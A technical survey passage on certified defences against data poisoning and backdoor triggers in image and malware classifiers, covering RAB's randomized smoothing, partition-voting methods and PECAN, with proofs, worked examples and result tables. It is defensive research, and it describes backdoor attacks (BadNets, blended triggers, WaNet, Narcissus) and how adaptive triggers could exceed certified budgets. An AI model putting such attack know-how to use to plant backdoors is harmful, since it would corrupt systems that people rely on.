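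Certified accuracy can still vary a little between triggers of equal size. Weber and colleagues trained their models on the poisoned images and counted votes on triggered test images, so the trigger could affect the votes they used to compute each radius. They also measured certified accuracy only on test images where the attack had fooled the undefended network, and these images differ between attacks. On ImageNette, certified accuracy ranged from 9% to 16% across the three triggers.

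Empirical accuracy depends directly on the trigger's shape, since some triggers are easier to learn or survive noise better, and on whether the attack works at all. The RAB appendix, which tests networks trained with differential privacy (a method that limits the influence of each example), lists the following success rates for the one-pixel attack.

| Trigger size and share of data poisoned | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
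|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 2% | 0.2% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| 1.0, 10% | 0.4% | 95.7% | 7.0% |

An attack that succeeds on 0.2% of images is useless as a test, because almost any defence will appear to stop it. The defender should first find a trigger and poisoning rate that succeed against undefended training, then check whether that attack is within the certified budget. If no attack within the budget succeeds without the defence, the certificate may still be correct, but it protects against changes that did little harm.

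### Undefended training and three filters

The simplest baseline is ordinary training on the poisoned data. It shows whether the attack works and how much accuracy the defence loses on clean images. In RAB's tables, this baseline's robust accuracy is necessarily 0%, because Weber and colleagues counted only the images on which the baseline failed.

They also compared RAB with three filters that remove training examples with unusual hidden features, which are the numbers a trained network computes for an image just before its output. The defender then trains a new model on the remaining examples.

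Activation clustering splits the features of the images with each label into two clusters. Suppose some images labelled "5" are really 1s with a trigger. The network classifies the real 5s by their strokes and the mislabelled 1s by the trigger, so the two groups may have different features and form separate clusters. The defender then removes a cluster that looks anomalous, for example because it is unusually small.

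The spectral signatures method uses a direction in feature space, rather than clusters, to identify poisoned examples. For each label, the defender subtracts the average feature vector from each example's feature vector, then uses a singular-value decomposition to find the direction in which the results vary most. Poisoned examples that share a trigger tend to lie far along this direction. The defender scores each example by the square of its position along it and deletes those with the highest scores. To decide how many to delete, the defender has to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

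The sphere filter removes examples that are too far from the centre of their class. Weber and colleagues' version first reduces the features to fewer dimensions. An attacker can evade the filter by keeping poisoned examples close enough to the centre.

RAB's protocol puts all three filters at a disadvantage, because a sample of 60 images has only about six per class. Splitting six images into clusters, or estimating their main direction of variation, is unreliable. Activation clustering still had higher empirical accuracy than RAB on MNIST, about 60% against 40%, while the other two filters stayed below 4%. Without activation clustering among the baselines, RAB would have appeared to beat the empirical defences on MNIST easily.

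The comparison is weaker still for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no hidden features. Weber and colleagues gave the filters the classifier's output vector instead. With three neighbours and two classes, as on Spambase, the votes can split in only four ways (3–0, 2–1, 1–2 or 0–3). If the output records the vote shares, the training sample of about 46 emails, 1% of Spambase, would have at most four different vectors. A filter would then have almost no information for telling backdoored emails from clean ones. The filters' robust accuracy of under 10% on Spambase is therefore weak evidence of how well filtering could protect a nearest-neighbour classifier.

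A better baseline would work on the stored examples, for instance by deleting those whose labels disagree with most of their neighbours' labels. If the defender uses a pretrained network to turn images into features before searching for neighbours, the three filters could use those features. Support vector machines that work on raw inputs also have no hidden layer for the filters to use.

### Certified baselines

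Weber and colleagues considered RAB the first certified defence against backdoors, so they had no certified figures to compare it with. A new defence can now be compared with several earlier certified defences, but these certify different things.

| Method | Changes to the training set | Trigger added to the test input |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing over labels | False labels only | Not covered |
| Bagging, or voting over separate parts | Any change to a limited number of examples | Not covered |
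| RAB | Changes to images, up to a combined L2 size | Not covered |
| BagFlip | A limited number of changed values in each of a limited number of examples | A limited number of changed values |
| PECAN | A limited number of insertions and deletions | Any change up to a stated size |

A fair comparison uses the same training data, the same test inputs and a budget that both methods can certify. BagFlip and PECAN are natural baselines for each other because both guarantees cover a trigger in the test input, but their radii use different units. Zhang and colleagues count insertions and deletions for PECAN, so a replacement counts as two changes and a radius of 100 covers 50 replacements, whereas BagFlip counts each replacement once. For randomized methods, the comparison should also state the number of models.

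Defences whose certificates do not cover the trigger can still be useful baselines in an attack experiment. Zhang and colleagues used BadNets and the malware attack to break defences certified only against poisoning without a trigger or only against evasion. The attacks exceeded the certified budgets, so they did not disprove the certificates, but they showed that protection against poisoning or evasion alone may not stop a backdoor attack.

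### Attacks and baselines expected now

RAB's filters and triggers were common choices when Weber and colleagues began the work in 2020. Abad and colleagues found that evaluation practice had changed little since then. In the 183 papers on backdoor defences they examined, dating from 2018 to 2025, more than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. BadNets and blended triggers were still the most common attacks. The newest of the five most common attacks and the newest of the five most common baselines both dated from 2021. Only 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it.

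Their own experiments suggest that the spectral signatures method is now too weak to serve as the main empirical baseline. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, attacks still succeeded on 64% of triggered images after filtering when 1% of the data was poisoned, and on 95% when 20% was poisoned. These are averages over several attacks and network designs. At the 1% rate, two other defences did better:

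- NAD, which retrains the suspect network under the guidance of a second network, reduced the success rate to 33%.
- PDB, in which the defender plants a backdoor of their own to override the attacker's, reduced it to 37%.

On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift, which searches the training data for a clean subset, kept accuracy high and the attack success rate near zero. Abad and colleagues ran all the defences with default settings and acknowledge that this probably understated how well some of them work. A comparison should also mention any extra resources a baseline needs. NAD, for example, uses a small set of clean images, which a voting defence does not need.

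A current evaluation would include BadNets and a blended trigger so that readers can compare it with older work. It would also include WaNet, which warps each image slightly, and Narcissus, a clean-label attack that evaded many of the defences in the review. A clean-label attacker can poison only images that already belong to the target class. That is about six images in a balanced sample of 60 digits, so such an attack would be very limited under RAB's protocol.

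Poisoning rates of 1% and 5% are the most common in the literature. Abad and colleagues recommend including a run with no poisoned data, because many defences reduce accuracy even without an attack. They also recommend reporting the running time, which only about 5% of papers do, and repeating each experiment. In ten repetitions of one BadNets experiment, the attack's success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. When the fine-tuning sample has 50 or 60 images, each repetition should draw a new sample, because the choice of images could change the result as much as the choice of defence.

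Some of these attacks will exceed any budget that the defender can certify. WaNet moves strokes and edges, which can make a large L2 change while leaving the image looking almost the same. The defender can still test it, but should report the result as empirical accuracy outside the certified budget. An attacker adapting to RAB could search for a trigger that stays recognisable under Gaussian noise, since every model trains on noisy images. Such an attack cannot break the guarantee within the certified budget, but it could lower the empirical accuracy and show how much of the gap between empirical and certified accuracy comes from weak attacks.

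## Certifying a neural network by adding noise to its training data

RAB applies randomized smoothing to a whole training set. It trains many networks, each on a noisy copy of the set, and has them vote on every test image. Weber and colleagues worked out how far the attacker's pattern can shift the votes and based a training and prediction procedure on the result.

### Training the networks and counting the votes

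The defender trains N networks, repeating three steps for each:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every training image, leaving the labels as they are.
2. Train a network on the noisy images in the usual way.
3. Compute a hash of the trained network's file, use the hash as a random seed to draw one extra noise image, and store that image with the network.

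To classify a test image, the defender takes four more steps:

1. Add each network's stored noise image to the test image and record the class that the network returns as one vote.
2. Find the two classes with the most votes.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p_A on the probability of the top class and an upper confidence bound p_B on the probability of the runner-up.
4. If p_A is greater than p_B, compute the certified radius and compare it with the size of the attack. Return the top class if the radius is large enough, and abstain in all other cases.

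A defender can compute the lower bound with the Clopper–Pearson method, as Wang and colleagues did. If n_A of the N votes go to the top class, the bound is the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters n_A and N − n_A + 1. When all the votes agree, this simplifies to α^(1/N).

The text of the RAB paper mentions lower bounds for both the top class and the runner-up, but the theorem requires an upper bound for the runner-up. If every vote went to the top class, a lower bound for the runner-up would be zero and the radius would be infinite.

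Setting p_B = 1 − p_A is always safe, but it gives a smaller radius than necessary when the votes are spread over many classes. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.6, the radius is 0.32 if p_B = 0.15, but only 0.13 if p_B is set to 0.4. A defender who estimates p_B separately has to divide the error rate α between the two bounds, because the certificate fails if either is wrong. Rose and Oprea divide α among all the classes and all the test images, so that every certificate in the test set holds at once with probability at least 1 − α.

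The proof also requires the defender to draw the noise once for each copy of the training data and keep it fixed during training. Image classifiers often train with fresh noise in every pass through the data, but a network could then average out the noise and recover the attacker's pattern. Fresh noise in each of 20 passes would give the network 20 noisy versions of the same pattern and reduce the provable radius by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

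Adding extra noise beyond the fixed noise does not invalidate the guarantee, because it only changes how the network trains on data that is already noisy. Rose and Oprea add such noise to each batch, the small group of images that a network processes in one training step. But no part of training may use the original images. If the defender chose when to stop training by measuring accuracy on them, the attacker's pattern could influence the network with no noise added to the pattern.

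### Telling two noisy datasets apart

The guarantee depends on how hard it is to tell statistically, from one noisy training set, whether the noise was added to the received images, which may contain the attacker's pattern, or to the clean ones. If the two cases are hard to tell apart, a network trained on the noisy set cannot depend much on the pattern.

A test for deciding between the two can make two kinds of error. A type I error is choosing "clean" for a copy of the received images, and a type II error is choosing "received" for a copy of the clean images. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933, shows that the best test compares how probable the observed noisy set is under each explanation. No other test with the same type I error rate has a lower type II error rate. Let β*(t) be the lowest type II error rate achievable when the type I error rate is at most t.

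Training a network and classifying an image with it can also serve as a test. Suppose the top class is "7" and the runner-up is "1". The test chooses "received" if the network predicts "7" and "clean" otherwise. Networks trained on copies of the received images predict "7" with probability at least p_A, so the type I error rate is at most 1 − p_A. The type II error rate is the probability that a network trained on a copy of the clean images predicts "7". This probability is at least β*(1 − p_A), the lowest type II error rate of any test whose type I error rate is at most 1 − p_A.

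The same argument limits the runner-up. This time, choose "clean" if the network answers "1" and "received" otherwise. The type I error rate is at most p_B, and the type II error rate is the probability that a network trained on a copy of the clean images does not answer "1". That probability is at least β*(p_B), so the probability of "1" is at most 1 − β*(p_B). The prediction therefore stays "7" if

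β*(1 − p_A) + β*(p_B) > 1.

This is Theorem 1 in RAB. It holds for any noise distribution and any training algorithm, because it depends on the network only through its vote probabilities. The defender can apply it without seeing the clean data, since p_A and p_B come from networks trained on the received images.

### The radius for Gaussian noise

Let s be the combined L2 size of the attacker's changes to all the training images. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the only useful evidence about which dataset lies behind a noisy copy is its position along the straight line between the two. Along that line, the two distributions are bell curves whose centres are s/σ standard deviations apart. The lowest type II error rates are then

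β*(1 − p_A) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ) and β*(p_B) = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p_B) − s/σ).

The earlier example had 60 images with a trigger of size 0.1, for a combined size of 0.775. With σ = 0.5, the best test that makes type I errors 5% of the time makes type II errors 54% of the time. If p_A is 95% and p_B is 5%, networks trained on copies of the clean images would predict "7" at least 54% of the time and "1" at most 46% of the time, so the prediction is safe.

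Putting the two expressions into Theorem 1 and solving for s gives

s < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues' formula for a single noisy image has the same form, with the whole training set now taking the place of the image. If r poisoned images share one trigger δ, then s = √r · ‖δ‖, and the largest trigger that the defender can certify has size

R = σ/(2√r) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

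This guarantee covers the pattern in the training images, but not the false labels or the trigger's effect on the test image.

To find the largest attack that RAB can certify on MNIST, suppose all 1,000 networks agree. With α = 0.001, p_A is 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.9931, and p_B is 1 − p_A = 0.0069. The values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.463 and −2.463, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is

R = 0.5/(2√r) · 4.926 = 1.23/√r.

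For a trigger of size 0.1, r can be at most (1.23/0.1)², which is 151 using the unrounded radius. This is the limit given earlier, 0.25% of the full MNIST training set. With 151 poisoned images, the radius is 0.1002, just larger than the trigger, but one more image reduces it to 0.0999 and the defence must abstain.

The radius is smaller when some networks disagree. If 950 of the 1,000 networks vote for the top class, the lower bound on p_A is 92.5% and the certificate covers about 50 images. If 900 do, the bound is about 87% and the certificate covers about 30.

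Weber and colleagues' prediction algorithm takes the trigger size and the number of poisoned images as inputs, but a defender rarely knows either. Leaving out √r and returning the limit on s is more useful, because a reader can work out many possible attacks from that limit. The table shows the largest number of poisoned images that a unanimous vote covers when σ = 0.5.

| Size of the trigger | With 1,000 networks | With 10,000 networks |
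|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 151 | 255 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 2 |

The last row gives the size of the change when one pixel is turned from black to white, as in the attack by Gu and colleagues. If 6,000 images, a tenth of the training set, were changed this way, the combined size would be 77, far above the limit of 1.23.

### In what sense the bound is tight

Weber and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, as Cohen and colleagues did for a single image. For any change that violates the condition in Theorem 1, they construct a classifier that has the vote probabilities p_A and p_B on the received data but gives a different majority answer after the change. The proof requires that p_A + p_B is at most 1 and that the other classes can share the remaining probability without any of them exceeding p_B.

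The constructed classifier is essentially the best test from the previous argument. It measures how far the training set has moved in the attacker's direction and outputs "7" or "1" accordingly. No ordinary training algorithm works this way, so an attack slightly larger than the radius might well fail against a real network.

To prove a larger radius, the defender would need information about the training algorithm or the data beyond the vote probabilities, for example that small changes to the images have little effect on the trained weights. Rose and Oprea leave this to future work. Their method uses different mathematics and covers many other kinds of noise, but it gives the same certificate as RAB for RAB's noise and budget.

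### Uniform noise

The defender can also draw the noise uniformly from an interval of width w. Noisy copies of the received images then fill a box in the space of all possible training sets, and noisy copies of the clean images fill an identical box that is slightly shifted. A copy in the overlap is equally probable under both datasets, so only a copy outside the overlap shows which dataset it came from.

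If r images share a trigger that changes pixel j by δ_j, the overlap is a fraction

(∏_j (1 − |δ_j|/w))^r

of each box, where a factor counts as zero if the pixel changes by more than w. The prediction is safe if this fraction is greater than 1 − (p_A − p_B)/2. If any pixel changes by w or more, the boxes do not overlap and no certificate is possible, however strongly the networks agree.

Uniform noise with w = 1.73 has a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose 1,000 networks trained with this noise vote unanimously, as in the Gaussian example, so that the overlap must exceed 51%. If the trigger changes one pixel by 0.1, the defender can certify the prediction against up to 11 poisoned images, compared with 151 under Gaussian noise. If a trigger of the same L2 size is spread evenly over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, poisoning a single image reduces the overlap to 20%, so the defender cannot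 certify the prediction against even one.

This is because, for small changes, the overlap depends mainly on their combined L1 size. A faint trigger spread over the whole image has a small L2 size but a large L1 size. Uniform noise can still be better for one concentrated change when the vote is less decisive. With p_A = 75% and p_B = 25%, it covers a change of 0.43 to a single pixel, while Gaussian noise covers 0.34.

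Weber and colleagues used Gaussian noise in all their experiments because it gave a larger radius. Rose and Oprea reached a similar conclusion when they combined noise with random sampling of the training set. On MNIST, uniform noise was competitive only when they limited the L1 size of the changes and the attacker poisoned less than 1.2% of the data.

### Noise on the test image

Each network in RAB is trained only on noisy images, so a test image without noise differs from its training data. Weber and colleagues found that this mismatch greatly reduced accuracy. They corrected it by adding a noise image, with the same standard deviation as the training noise, to every test image.

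The noise added to the test image comes from a random number generator seeded with the SHA-256 hash of the trained network's file, so the same network always gets the same noise. The whole procedure, from training the network to classifying the noisy test image, is therefore still a fixed function of the training set and the test image. Theorem 1 allows any such function, so the proof holds without modification. The theorem does not assume that the function is smooth, so it applies even though a tiny change to the network produces a completely different hash.

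Weber and colleagues write that adding independent noise to the test image would weaken the bound, but this does not seem to follow from their theorem. Their guarantee compares two predictions on the same test image. If the defender drew a separate noise image for each network without using a hash, the noise would have the same distribution in both predictions. It would not help to tell which training set the network came from, so the radius for the training images would stay the same. Independent noise would also let the certificate cover the trigger on the test image, as in the joint guarantee described earlier and in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

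Weber and colleagues ran RAB with and without the hash-seeded noise, using the blended trigger and σ = 0.2. The noise raised certified accuracy substantially, especially at small radii. The gain was largest on ImageNette, from about 20% to about 80%. Without the noise, most of the votes were wrong or too divided to certify, so a defender who copies only the training half of the method should expect poor results.

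### Results on three image datasets

The table shows the main results for neural networks. The first two columns of percentages are accuracies on clean images. The other columns cover only triggered images that fooled the undefended network. The last three columns are empirical accuracies for the three filters described earlier.

| Dataset and trigger | Undefended, clean | RAB, clean | RAB, certified | RAB, empirical | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Sphere filter |
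|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one pixel | 92.7% | 92.6% | 23.5% | 41.2% | 64.3% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| MNIST, four pixels | 92.7% | 92.6% | 24.1% | 40.7% | 56.9% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| MNIST, blended | 92.9% | 92.6% | 23.1% | 39.6% | 63.6% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel | 59.9% | 56.7% | 24.5% | 42.9% | 31.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10, four pixels | 59.4% | 56.8% | 24.1% | 42.8% | 28.9% | 31.4% | 15.0% |
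| CIFAR-10, blended | 60.5% | 56.8% | 24.1% | 42.8% | 27.4% | 28.0% | 16.5% |
| ImageNette, one pixel | 93.0% | 91.6% | 15.9% | 38.6% | 44.7% | 47.8% | 29.6% |
| ImageNette, four pixels | 93.7% | 91.5% | 12.6% | 38.4% | 54.2% | 52.8% | 42.1% |
| ImageNette, blended | 94.8% | 91.8% | 9.2% | 29.9% | 46.3% | 18.4% | 31.0% |

RAB lowers accuracy on clean images by at most 0.3 percentage points on MNIST, 3.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNette. The noise might have lowered it further without the pretrained weights.

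Empirical comparisons between RAB and the filters are mixed. On CIFAR-10, RAB classified about 43% of the triggered images correctly, compared with 31% for the best filter. On ImageNette, activation clustering beat RAB by 6 to 16 percentage points, and spectral signatures also did better than RAB against the one-pixel and four-pixel triggers. Weber and colleagues describe RAB's empirical accuracy as comparable with that of the filters, but only RAB provides a certificate.

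The certified figures look low beside the 80% from the experiment with test-time noise, which used the same dataset, trigger and noise level as the 9.2% in the last row. The most likely explanation is that the table includes only triggered images that the undefended network misclassified, which are probably harder than average. With a trigger as faint as 0.1, many of them may lie close to the boundary between two classes, where the votes of the RAB networks are also divided. The table omits the number of images behind each percentage, which may be small if the attack rarely succeeded.

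A classifier that always predicts the same class would have a certified accuracy of about 10% on these ImageNette images if the ten classes were equally common among them. RAB's 9.2% is no better than that, and its 12.6% is only slightly better. RAB is still far more useful, because it is also about 92% accurate on clean images, but its ImageNette certificates add little protection for the images that the attack affected.

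On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of about 24% is clearly better than giving the same answer for every image would achieve. For this 24% of images, the defender knows that the answer is correct and that removing the attacker's pattern from the training images would not change it. For another 16 to 19%, RAB's answer was correct, but there was no proof that the pattern had no effect on it.

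### Choosing the noise level

Doubling σ doubles the radius if the votes stay the same, but more noise makes the networks less accurate and less likely to agree. With two classes, and ignoring the uncertainty from counting votes, the radius is 0.41 if 95% of the votes go to the correct class at σ = 0.25. Doubling σ to 0.5 gives a larger radius only if the correct class keeps more than about 79% of the votes.

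In Weber and colleagues' experiments, increasing the noise level σ lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at larger ones. At each noise level, certified accuracy declined gradually as the radius increased, then dropped suddenly to zero at the largest radius that a unanimous vote can prove. That radius is 2.46σ for 1,000 networks and 1.83σ for 200. A defender should therefore decide which attack budget matters, rule out any σ for which even a unanimous vote cannot certify that budget, and compare certified accuracy at that budget for the remaining noise levels.

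The required noise grows with the square root of the number of poisoned images. Suppose 600 MNIST training images are poisoned, or 1% of the full set, and all 1,000 networks agree on a prediction. To certify that prediction against a trigger of size 0.1, σ must be about 1, which is as large as the whole range from black to white. For a trigger of size 1, σ must be about 10, and the noise would hide the digits.

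Rose and Oprea identify this growth as RAB's main weakness. Every network trains on all the poisoned images, so only the noise can hide them, and noise strong enough to hide many images makes accurate prediction impossible. When they ran RAB on full training sets, its certified accuracy fell to zero at low poisoning rates.

Making the training algorithm less sensitive might strengthen agreement at the same noise level. Weber and colleagues tried this by training the networks with differential privacy, but certified accuracy did not improve significantly.

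### The cost of more networks

More networks also increase the largest possible radius, but very slowly. With σ = 0.5 and a trigger of size 0.1, 1,000 networks that all agree can certify a prediction against 151 poisoned images. Certifying against 300 would take about 26,000 networks that all agree, and 600 would take about 14 million.

In RAB's own experiments, each network took little compute to train because it needed only fine-tuning on 50 to 100 images. Training from random weights on a full dataset takes much more. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for their MNIST comparison, each for 20 passes through the 60,000 training images, which meant processing 12 billion images in total.

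Prediction is also slow, because all N networks have to classify every test image. Weber and colleagues report that their exact method for nearest-neighbour classifiers took 2.5 seconds to certify one input, two to three times faster than RAB with neural networks on MNIST and six to seven times faster on CIFAR-10. These ratios imply that RAB with neural networks took roughly 5 to 8 seconds per MNIST image and 15 to 18 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. At 15 seconds each, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours. The networks are independent, so a defender with enough hardware can train and run them in parallel, but the total computation stays the same.

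## Certifying a neural network by training on separate parts of the data

Voting over networks trained on separate parts of the training set needs no noise, unlike RAB, because each poisoned image is used to train only one network. Levine and Feizi (2020) used this idea in *Deep Partition Aggregation* to certify neural networks against arbitrary insertions and deletions of training examples. Their certificate comes from an exact count of votes, so it has no error probability, and the defender can reuse the same networks for any number of test inputs.

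### Splitting the data and counting the votes

The defender chooses the number of parts, k, and then takes four steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by k and use the remainder as the number of the example's part.
3. Train one network on each part.
4. Have all k networks vote on a test image and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one with the lower number.

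With a hashed partition, each insertion or deletion changes only one part and can reduce the lead by at most two votes. If n_c networks vote for the top class c, the prediction survives any

r = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

insertions and deletions. The maximum is over all other classes c′, the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and 1[c′ < c] equals 1 if c′ would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one.

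Suppose 50 networks classify an image, with 38 votes for "7", seven for "1" and five for "9". The lead over "1" is 31. Because "1" would win a tie, we subtract 1 to get 30, then halve it to get r = 15. After 15 changes, the count is at worst 23 to 22, and "7" still wins. One more change could make it 22 to 23. If "1" had started with eight votes, 15 changes could produce a tie at 23, which "1" would win, so r would be 14.

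A certificate for 15 changes covers 15 added copies with a trigger, as in the attack by Gu and colleagues. It covers only seven replaced images, because a replacement can change the training data of two networks and so counts as two changes. With 50 parts, for instance, turning a pixel from 0 to 255 raises the hash by 255 and moves the image five parts along. The formula also counts a false label as two changes, but the pixel-sum hash ignores labels. A relabelled image therefore stays in the same part and affects only one network, so the same lead covers 15 relabelled images.

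The proof requires each network to depend only on its own part of the data. Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part before training and fixed the random seed. They also found that the standard code for their network normalised images using constants computed from the whole training set, so one poisoned image could have influenced every network. They computed separate constants for each part instead.

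### More parts, weaker networks

The certificate cannot exceed half the number of networks. Dividing the data into more parts raises this limit but leaves each network less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three datasets. The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified |
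|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, a network trained on 20 digits is wrong about half the time, but the wrong votes are spread over nine classes, so the class with the most votes is usually right. The certified 509 changes are 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the best result is nine changes, or 0.018%, and dividing the data further lowers that number. With 1,000 parts, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even without an attack.

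Training takes fairly little compute because each network uses so few images. At the reported times per network, the 3,000 MNIST networks take about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, and the 50 CIFAR-10 networks take about 75 minutes.

A variant for attackers who can change only labels shows how much the shortage of data matters. The defender first learns image features from the whole training set without using its labels. All the networks share these features, so each needs labels only to train a small final classifier. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of the vote from 44.5% to 89.0%, and half of the test images had certificates against 392 false labels.

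This variant does not protect against backdoors, because a trigger in the training images could corrupt the shared features and affect every network. Features learned from outside data would avoid the problem if the attacker could not alter that data. Each network's vote would again depend on only one part of the training set, and CIFAR-10 could probably support many more parts. As with RAB's pretrained weights, the certificate would then depend on trusting the source of the features.

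*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Voting among base models trained on separate parts of the data comes within a constant factor of this limit if those models learn as efficiently as possible. If the conjecture is true, better ways of counting votes can improve the certificate only by a constant factor, and larger gains would have to come from base models that need fewer examples.

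### Getting more from the votes

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced Finite Aggregation, which divides the data into smaller parts and uses each part to train several networks. For example, a defender could divide the data into 800 parts and train 800 networks on 16 parts each. Each network would see 2% of the data, the same as with 50 separate parts. A changed example could affect 16 of the 800 networks, which is also 2%, so simply counting the affected networks would give about the same certificate as using 50 separate parts.

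The improvement comes from taking into account which networks share a part. An attacker gains the most from changing a part if all 16 networks trained on it vote for the top class. If 76% of the networks vote for that class and their votes are independent, all 16 vote for it for only about 1% of the parts. The defender calculates the most an attacker could gain from each part, then counts how many of the most damaging parts it would take to overturn the top class's lead. Compared with Deep Partition Aggregation, this method raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB. In the example, the defender would have to train 16 times as many networks.

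*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which each network votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. In the example with 50 networks, the five that vote for "9" do not affect the margin between "7" and "1" in a simple vote. If all five score "7" above "1", the second-round count is 43 to 7, which would raise the certificate from 15 changes to 17. The defender must also check whether the attacker could eliminate "7" in the first round or bring a stronger rival into the second, so the final certificate may be smaller.

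Combining the run-off with a boosted version of Deep Partition Aggregation improved on the previous best results by around 12% to 27%. This comparison does not separate the effect of the run-off from that of the boosted version.

All these methods assume that one changed example can switch a network's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many false labels each network can withstand. If every network in the 50-part example could withstand two false labels, the attacker would need three to switch one vote and 48 to switch the 16 votes that overturn the result. The certificate would therefore cover 47 false labels instead of 15.

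In experiments with this method, splitting the data into a few parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many when the base models were themselves robust. Splitting did not always make full use of a model's own robustness. The exact calculation works only for sufficiently wide networks and covers only changes to labels, not triggers in training images.

Partition voting has a further drawback for graph neural networks, which classify items partly by the links between them. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), dividing the links among more than about 30 parts made the vote less accurate than a network that ignored the links. Co-training and self-training, in which models label additional examples for each other or for themselves, generally restored accuracy on clean data to 70–80%.

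### What the count leaves open

The vote count accounts for the corrupted training data but not for the trigger's own effect on the test input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes voting defences as protection against backdoors on the assumption that the trigger would fail if the training data were clean. This assumption is plausible when the trigger is a single bright pixel in the corner of a digit image, because a network trained on clean digits is unlikely to rely on that pixel.

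The assumption failed in an experiment on malware. In an earlier version of the PECAN paper, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,000 networks on separate parts of EMBER after poisoning 0.1% of the programs. The vote gave a wrong answer with a certificate for 2% of the malware without triggers and 25% of the malware with them. The certificates allowed for all the poisoned programs, so an ensemble trained on the clean data would have made the same errors on the triggered malware.

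### Checking each network against the trigger

PECAN combines the vote with a test-time verifier, a program that tries to prove that no trigger within a stated limit can change a network's answer. The defender splits the data and trains the networks as before. For each test input, the defender runs the verifier on every network and counts a network as abstaining if the verifier cannot prove it immune.

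Zhang and colleagues mainly used a verifier called CROWN-IBP, which works in part by replacing each pixel value with a range and carrying the ranges through the network. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, the network is immune. The ranges are often wider than necessary, so the verifier may fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

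The defender also includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective to keep the ranges narrow. Most experiments used small, fully connected networks because the verifier abstained more often on deeper and more complex ones.

Let N₁ be the number of certified votes for the top class, N₂ the number for the runner-up, and N₃ the number of abstentions. In the worst case, the trigger turns every abstaining network into a vote for the runner-up, and each changed training example switches one more vote. The certificate then covers

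r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋

insertions and deletions, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one.

In the earlier example, 38 networks voted for "7", seven for "1" and five for "9". Suppose the verifier cannot prove immunity for six of the networks voting for "7" and two of those voting for "1". Then N₁ = 32, N₂ = 5 and N₃ = 8, which gives r = 9 instead of 15. After nine changes, "7" has at least 23 votes and "1" has at most 22.

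If a network that voted for the top class abstains, the margin falls by two, because that class loses a certified vote and the runner-up may gain one. If a network that voted for the runner-up abstains, the margin stays the same, because the runner-up already keeps that vote in the worst case. If 16 of the 38 networks voting for "7" abstained and all the others were certified, the margin would be negative, and the defender would have no certificate for the triggered image even if the training data were clean. A radius of zero means that the certificate covers the trigger but no corrupted training examples.

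With more than two classes, the published formula can overstate the radius, because it chooses the runner-up before removing the abstentions. Suppose 30 networks vote for "7", 11 for "1" and nine for "9", and the only abstentions are the 11 networks that voted for "1". The formula gives N₂ = 0 and r = 9. But the trigger could make all 11 vote for "9", giving it 20 votes, and changing six training examples could then put "9" ahead by 26 to 24. The correct radius is 5. A defender should therefore compute the radius against every rival class and report the smallest. This problem cannot occur on two-class datasets such as EMBER.

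When computed correctly, the certificate gives the joint guarantee described earlier. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a defender can compute it from a poisoned training set and a triggered image. The limits on insertions, deletions and trigger size are the same going from clean to poisoned as from poisoned to clean, so the certificate also covers the unknown clean data and image.

### Accuracy and running time compared with BagFlip

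PECAN's main comparison is with BagFlip, which trains its networks on random, noisy samples of the data. In these tests, the trigger could change one feature of the test input, such as one pixel. On CIFAR-10 and EMBER, PECAN had much higher certified accuracy than BagFlip at every poisoning rate. The two methods had similar accuracy without certification.

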